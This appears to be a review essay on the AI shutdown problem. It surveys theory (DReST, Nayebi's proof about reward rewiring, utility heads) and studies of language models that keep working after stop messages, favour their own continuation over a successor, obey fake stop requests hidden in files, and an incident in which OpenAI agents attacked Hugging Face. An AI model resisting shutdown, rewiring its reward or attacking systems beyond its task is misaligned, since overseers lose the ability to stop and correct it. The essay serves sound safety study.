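|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.995 |
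| Gemma 4 12B | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.998 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 0.06 | 0.65 | 0.990 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.04 | 0.88 | 0.993 |

A second test used 500 questions like the one about the legal case. It matters more than the first because the models had trained only on choices with certain outcomes, so it checks the theory's prediction that neutrality will carry over to choices between risks. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, DReST reduced the share of answers in which the model gave something up to influence shutdown by 5 to 20 percentage points. When there was little to gain from influencing shutdown, the share fell by 17 to 27 points.

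So the training carries over to some extent in all four models. But Thornley's theory requires agents that never pay such costs, and a fall of 5 points is small. The models were also answering multiple-choice questions about a hypothetical shutdown, not acting on a real computer where they could disable something. The researchers suggest that companies could apply DReST to their existing training environments after adding clear ways for an agent to end its run or ask for more time.

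### Does the shutdown problem need restating?

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, David Thorstad argues that Thornley's solution gives up too much performance to solve a problem nobody has properly established. He restates the problem as designing agents that, in specified circumstances, shut down on request and don't try to prevent such requests, but otherwise pursue their goals competently. For arguments about human extinction, these circumstances are those where the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe.

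He also drops the requirement that an agent not cause a shutdown request. He sees nothing wrong with an agent encouraging people to stop it if it is about to cause a catastrophe. This seems right for an honest warning, but Soares and colleagues had in mind an agent that frightens people into pressing the button. A better rule might allow warnings but forbid an agent to provoke a request by deception or harm.

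Requiring an agent to accept shutdown only in certain circumstances, such as when it is about to cause a catastrophe, helps less than it seems to, because an agent with a flawed goal may not recognise those circumstances. Its designers would then need it to accept shutdown in every situation that looks the same to the agent, including many harmless ones.

Thornley proves that an agent will reliably prevent a button press if it prefers what it expects without a press to what it expects after one. Thorstad's main criticism is that nobody in Thornley's model asks the agent to stop. He argues that a request is evidence that carrying on may be disastrous, as in the off-switch game, and that an agent that cares about people's wishes may also want to comply simply because they asked. He compares such an agent to a dog that would rather eat something disgusting but drops it when told to.

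This reply works for an agent whose goal includes what people want, but not for a paperclip maker with a fixed reward function, because a request gives it no new information about the value of paperclips. Though Thorstad accepts that one could assume that agents don't care about human preferences, he says this assumption needs its own defence. That demand is reasonable when predicting how future AI systems will behave, but designers who know that their reward function leaves things out have good reason to plan for the worse case, in which agents don't care.

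Thorstad makes a similar criticism of a result by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár. They assume that an agent is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its training, and show that in some new situations most of these goals would lead it to avoid shutdown. Thorstad replies that trained systems generalize from what they have learned, so a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake, for example, probably won't steal an albino one.

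His objection to POST is that a longer run is often better for everybody. Suppose a short run earns 2 coins and a long one earns 200. The DReST agent chooses each half the time and averages 101 coins. It also gets a perfect usefulness score, because the score compares each run only with others of the same length. The gap can be arbitrarily large. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

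Choosing at random matters less outside training, where an agent usually can't fix the length of its run. The loss there comes from refusing to give anything up for more time, and in the legal case it is 5.5 − 5.1 = 0.4. Any agent that lets people stop it while it could do more work will have some loss of this kind. Thorstad's objection is strongest where people would want the agent to keep itself running, as in the flat battery case.

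### A proof that no single reward is enough

Aran Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, argues that designers should stop trying to put everything into one reward. He considers a class of environments that contain three things:

1. The agent can take an action that shuts it down for good, after which it receives a reward of 0 for ever.
2. It can take an action that rewires its reward, so that every later step pays a fixed amount more than twice as large as any genuine reward.
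3. Some states are catastrophic for people but give the agent a positive reward.

His proposition is that no single reward function can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements across this class if the agent maximises the discounted sum of its rewards. He proves it by taking each element in turn. If carrying on has a positive value, the agent won't choose to shut down. If genuine rewards are at most 10 and γ is 0.9, honest work is worth at most 100, while a rewired reward of 21 per step is worth 210, so the agent rewires itself. If a very valuable resource lies beyond a catastrophic state, the agent goes through the catastrophe to reach it.

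The first step is the weakest, because a reward function could make continuing after a button press worth less than 0. The argument depends mostly on the other two elements, which the class contains by definition.

The proposition doesn't cover Holtman's counterfactual planners, because they don't maximise their reward in the real world. This is true even of the SI agent, for which Holtman constructed a reward of 1 for each step that follows the prescribed policy. An agent that really pursued this reward would get at most 10 by following the policy at γ = 0.9 and could get 30 by rewiring the reward to 3 per step, but the SI agent never compares the two.

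Two of the three temptations can still appear inside the planning world. An SI agent may plan to tamper with the registers that hold its paperclip count, and it will plan to pass through a catastrophic state if *R* rewards it for doing so. Holtman relies on the reward cap, the guarded zones and the stop button for these cases. The proposition therefore describes dangers that remain after the button is removed from the plan, but it doesn't refute counterfactual planning.

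Nayebi's proposition looks harder to reconcile with Holtman's 2019 claim that an agent maximising a single reward function can meet all five requirements, but the two results concern different environments. Holtman's agent receives compensation for a button press, so a shutdown isn't worth 0 to it. His proofs also exclude hostile worlds such as the one with the Bribal Cat, and an action that more than doubles every later reward is the same kind of temptation. Nayebi's proposition covers a whole class of environments that contain such an action, while Holtman expects engineers to keep such temptations away from the agent.

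### Five goals in order of priority

Nayebi's alternative gives the agent five separate scores, which he calls utility heads:

| Head | What it scores |
|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off |
| Access to the switch | A penalty for changing the chance that the off switch works |
| Truthfulness | +1 if everything the agent says is true, −1 otherwise |
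| Low impact | A penalty for changing how well it could achieve a range of other goals |
| Task | Ordinary reward, between −*B* and *B* |

The agent maximises a weighted sum of the five. The weights must be far enough apart that no gain further down the list can make up for failing to wait. If *B* = 1 and the smallest possible impact penalty is 0.5, the weights 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 meet his conditions. An agent that waits but then lies, has the greatest possible impact and gets the worst task result scores 10 − 6 − 5 − 1 = −2. An agent that acts without approval scores at most −10 + 6 + 1 = −3, even if it does everything else perfectly.

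Waiting is therefore best however confident the agent is and however often the human errs. The gardening robot would ask about rotten trees too. Since it also has to be truthful, its owner could rely on what it says about the rot. But somebody has to approve every action, and if the owner says yes to everything, the agent will carry out harmful plans. Nayebi also proves that an agent can meet the requirements for a single round and still leave people worse off.

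Training will not produce these scores exactly. For a single round, Nayebi shows that the probability of failure is at most *C*(ε₁ + 4ε₂), where ε₁ is how far the agent's plan falls short of the best one and ε₂ is the largest error in its learned score. The constant *C* depends on the gaps between the weights and is 3.2 for the weights above. Even if both errors are only 0.01, on scores that range from about −29 to 17, the bound is 16%, which is high for a safety mechanism.

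The guarantee gets much weaker over many rounds, because a gain in later rounds may outweigh the loss from failing to wait now. Nayebi's conditions on the weights can all hold only if γ is below one third, and sometimes it must be lower still. A reward three steps ahead is then weighted at less than 4%, so the agent hardly plans at all. For more patient agents, he proposes clipping the rewards, or cutting off values beyond a set size. But clipping every round in the same way also limits what the agent gains by waiting now, so it isn't clear that this would help. The limit on failures also grows quickly with the number of rounds. At γ = 0.3, it contains a factor of about 72,600 after ten rounds, so the errors would have to be tiny for the limit to be useful.

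The weighted sum is a single reward, and the agent maximizes its discounted total over many rounds. If the agent could rewire that reward, Nayebi's own proposition would apply to it. His theorem avoids this by assuming that the five heads stay in place in every round. He also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an agent modified by an intruder will ever break the requirements, though people can check its behavior over a fixed number of steps. Like Holtman's agents, Nayebi's agent needs a compute core that nobody can tamper with, including the agent itself.

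## Stopping present-day AI agents

Language-model agents have no separate planning world for engineers to edit. The program around the model can still stop the agent by not carrying out the model's commands, as the SI agent's program does in stop mode. But people often tell the agent to stop in a message that the model processes with the rest of its input. Whether the agent obeys then depends on what the model has learned, and researchers have begun to measure this.

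### A shutdown in the middle of a task

In *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (2026), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish gave thirteen models a list of maths problems. The models had to run a command to get each new problem. Partway through, they received a message that running the command again would start a script to shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

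In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the instruction added that it should allow the shutdown even if this interfered with the task, but fell to 2% when the instruction put shutdown above everything else.

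Thorstad warns against drawing broad conclusions from one study of one task, in which nothing harmful would have happened if the model had continued. The resistance came largely from Grok 4, and he thinks the results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. The three most resistant models date from 2025, so the rates may not apply to newer models.

### Survival, the task or the instructions

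A model might resist shutdown because it tends to keep itself running, because it is trying to finish its task, or because it can't tell which instruction takes priority. In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind tried to separate these explanations. They ran a similar test on the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each condition. Their measure was stricter, because they counted the model as complying only if its next action let the shutdown go ahead.

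| Instructions to the model | When the shutdown came | Runs in which it complied |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown | Before it had submitted its answers | 7% |
| Allow a shutdown if one comes | Before it had submitted its answers | 84% |
| Allowing a shutdown comes before every other instruction | Before it had submitted its answers | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace it and its own files will be wiped | Before it had submitted its answers | 100% |
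| No clarification of priorities | After it had submitted its answers | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three conditions, over 500 runs each.

The last two rows count against a strong survival drive. A model with one should resist most when it expects to be wiped, and it should still resist after finishing its answers. The other two explanations are harder to tell apart. The clearer instruction removed the ambiguity, but it also released the model from its task, so a model that was trying to finish would have complied too. Grok 4's rate of 67% is hard to attribute to confusion, because its instructions covered exactly this conflict.

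Some of the models may not have taken the shutdown seriously. In a third of the runs where Gemini had no prior instruction about shutdown and failed to comply, its written reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. That share rose to 89% in the smaller number of failures that followed an instruction to allow shutdown. The exact wording of the instructions also mattered a good deal. When the DeepMind researchers tried the clarified instructions from Schlatter and his co-authors in their own test, those instructions worked less well than the DeepMind researchers' own. The DeepMind researchers concluded that the test was too noisy to rule out a mild preference for survival.

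Critics commenting on their post replied that a drive to finish the task is exactly what the theory predicts. They are right about the theory, since the agent in the background example blocks its button without any wish to survive. One of the DeepMind researchers answered that a goal people supply in the instructions is much less worrying than one the model carries between contexts, because people can put limits in the same instructions. That works only if somebody foresees the conflict and words the limit well. Given a plain instruction to allow shutdown, Gemini still failed to comply in 16% of runs.

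Another commenter cited an Anthropic experiment whose results are harder to attribute to an unfinished task. The researchers gave the models no explicit goal and told them that a replacement would have the same priorities, yet most models acted against the replacement. Anthropic suspected that the causes were a combination of self-preservation, faulty reasoning and distrust of the setup.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and Moresca, 2026) tested 23 models for a survival bias without asking them about it directly. Each model judged whether one AI system should replace another, and it judged each case twice, once in the role of the system in use and once in the role of the proposed successor. A consistent judge would recommend the same system both times, but most of the models based their recommendation on their role rather than the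 merits in more than 40% of cases. In the role of the system in use, they invented drawbacks to switching that they dismissed when in the successor's role.

The bias persisted even when keeping the old system was a security risk. It weakened when the models had more time to reason or when the prompt described the successor as a continuation of the same model. The bias is better evidence of a drive to continue than the maths test results, since the models had no half-finished job to complete. However, a model might argue for whichever side it has been assigned. The test also measured the models' recommendations, and making a biased recommendation is quite different from resisting an order to stop.

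### Stop requests in ordinary work

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) turned recordings of agents at work into shutdown tests. They cut off each recording at some point, added a stop request and recorded how a model responded. They used 50 tasks from the software repair set SWE-bench Verified, 50 from Terminal-Bench 2, where agents work by typing commands, and 50 sessions of real developers using a coding agent. With seven models, six stop requests and ten cut-off points, this made 63,000 planned tests. Thornley, a co-author, also works on training agents to be neutral about when they are shut down.

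The requests ranged from "Stop now, please" to messages about a cancelled task, a failure elsewhere in the company or a nearly exhausted computing budget. A model could stop, postpone, refuse or first check a cryptographic signature to confirm that the request came from its operator. The researchers counted postponing, refusing and carrying on with the task as non-compliance. The overall non-compliance rates were 0.8% on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% in the developer sessions.

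The models differed most on Terminal-Bench. The last two columns come from separate runs in which the models could not check a signature.

| Model | Non-compliance | Stopped | Non-compliance without a signature check | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 73.9% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 71.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 94.1% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
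| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 98.8% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 99.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 99.7% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 93.9% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

The first two columns don't add up to 100% because some replies, such as empty or malformed ones, fell into neither group. The non-compliance rate therefore understates how often agents didn't stop when asked. DeepSeek's non-compliance rate was 8.5%, but it stopped in only 71.5% of tests. Across all seven models, an operator who told 1,000 agents to stop during these tasks could expect about 903 to stop, 36 not to comply and 60 to give no clear decision.

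The fake requests were hidden in files and query results that the agents read while working, and the right response was to ignore them and carry on. Some of the models that were quickest to obey a real request were also the easiest to stop with a fake one. If a model obeys any text telling it to stop, anyone who can write to a file it reads can stop it. The SI agent avoids this because its stop signal goes to the program and doesn't depend on the model reading a message. Holtman's remote centre uses the same remedy as the signature check, since it signs the messages it sends to the car factory.

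Caution about forgeries probably doesn't explain all the non-compliance without signatures. In 77% of those cases across the two benchmarks, the model continued its task without registering a refusal or delay.

The tests also give some evidence about why models resist being stopped. With the signature check available, non-compliance was lowest in all three settings when models were told the task had been cancelled, at 0.5%, 1.1% and 0.3%. This is consistent with models resisting in order to finish the task, since a cancelled task leaves nothing to finish. A model that wanted to keep running would have as much reason to resist this request as any other. The comparison is only suggestive because the six requests differed in several ways at once.

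A separate AI model sorted the agents' stated reasons. On Terminal-Bench, 39% of the non-compliant replies described the request as suspicious and 22% gave priority to the task. On SWE-bench, 52% gave no reason. The sorting model was not asked about self-preservation and would probably have put any reply that mentioned it under "other", so these figures don't measure how common that motive is.

Part of the non-compliance is plain confusion. In the developer sessions, agents agreed to stop but used the command for postponing in 46% of their non-compliant replies to the direct request. Doubts about the sender explain less of the non-compliance in those sessions than one might expect, because 61% of all the non-compliant replies there came after a successful signature check.

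Non-compliance also varied with how late the request came. On SWE-bench, it rose from 0.3% near the start of a recording to 1.2% near the end, and claims that the work was nearly finished became more common in later replies. On Terminal-Bench, it peaked at 4.5% around the middle and fell to 1.9% at the end. Much of this decline came from Qwen, because it treated fewer of the later requests as suspicious.

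Models may behave better when they recognise a test. Two other AI models estimated the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. Their estimates averaged 0.95 and 0.98 for the two benchmarks and 0.79 for the developer sessions, close to the 0.81 for transcripts from real use. By this measure, the developer sessions are the more realistic test.

ShutdownMod tests only what an agent does after a shutdown request arrives. An agent that persuaded its operator never to send one would score as fully compliant, although such persuasion would break the second of Soares and colleagues' requirements. Biyani and colleagues also tested only goals given in the models' instructions, and they blocked all the models' commands, so a recorded stop doesn't prove that a running process would have ended.

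### Noticing in time

People can't stop an agent until they know that it needs stopping. From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents under test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the dates of its response:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected its own data |
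| 19 July | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert, which nobody yet connected with Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence that its own agents might be responsible, and blocked the test |
| 23 July | OpenAI had shut down all known work involving this family of models |
| 29 July | OpenAI found and shut down one more version |

Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates OpenAI's enquiry a day earlier. He says OpenAI recognised the connection when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

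Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion itself, without knowing where it came from. OpenAI's ability to shut down its agents did not help during the attack, however obedient the agents might have been. A week passed between the end of the attack and the discovery on 20 July, enough time for an agent that takes one step per second to take about 600,000 steps.

*Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that an agent stopped late may already have delegated work, scheduled later actions or started programs that carry on without it. Files and settings it leaves behind can affect other agents, and stopping it may trigger further activity. The paper recommends shutting all of this down together, using records that the agents can't change. But this works only on what the operator still controls, so it can't retrieve information an agent has already sent to someone outside.

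After the incident, OpenAI changed its rules so that staff receive an alert within 30 minutes of a detected problem and unresolved problems automatically pause the work, CyberScoop reported in August 2026. This is partly an automatic interlock, because work no longer continues by default when nobody makes a decision, but it still depends on detecting the problem. OpenAI later ran its automatic review system on recordings from the incident and says the system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

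People may fail to stop a machine even when the danger is visible and the stop button is marked. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes an accident at a railway station near Boston in February 2026, when a man became caught in an escalator. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the stop button beside them, and he died ten days later. Perez also had two language models classify reports of harm involving AI, and they found no stop at all in about 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept. Where a stop had been possible, cases of informational, economic and societal harm mostly lacked someone with the authority to order it, while cases involving physical harm or AI agents mostly lacked the technical means.

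### Stop buttons in law

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow effective human oversight. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. The people overseeing a system must be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state.

An SI crane that stops with its load in the air would hardly meet the last part of this duty, but one whose shutdown policy lowers the load would come closer. The wording covers only the means of stopping, so a system could have a reliable stop button and still have an incentive to keep people from using it. Perez adds that the Act leaves open who may stop the system and when, what makes a state safe, and who is accountable if nobody acts in time.

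The duty doesn't apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules, as the National Law Review reported that month. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and on 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products such as machinery.

Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. None fully specified how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when a system may restart. The United States has no federal law for stopping AI systems, although a member of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026.

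Governments can also use export controls to restrict AI models. On 12 June 2026, a US government directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign nationals, so it withdrew both models for everyone. It redeployed Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, after training a filter to block the known method of bypassing its safeguards. The order shows that a government can get a widely used model withdrawn quickly, but it relied on a company that complied and could cut off access from its own servers.

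### Company thresholds and pauses

AI companies also set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards or a pause. For example, a company might set a threshold for finding security holes in software and test each new model against it.

A company threshold resembles the SI agent's power limit, but the power limit stops the agent automatically, and people decide afterwards whether to restart it. With a company threshold, people periodically test the model, judge whether it has crossed the threshold and then decide what to do. The model keeps running in the meantime unless the company has set up an automatic pause.

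Human testers can look for dangerous abilities that U_p leaves out because they earn the model no reward, and they can recognise a false alarm. They can also apply a threshold to language models, which don't compute anything like U_p. But people who want to release a product may interpret an unclear result in the product's favour, and they can change the rules. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

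The power limit doesn't completely remove this problem, because the machine's owners can raise U_max after a stop they regard as a false alarm, though the machine would be off while they decided.

A company may also pause without crossing a published threshold. On 25 July 2026, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the internal model involved in the Hugging Face attack and of models derived from it. That September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and coordinating checks as capabilities grow. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day. Perez objects that such proposals concern the pace of development and do not explain how to stop a system already running.
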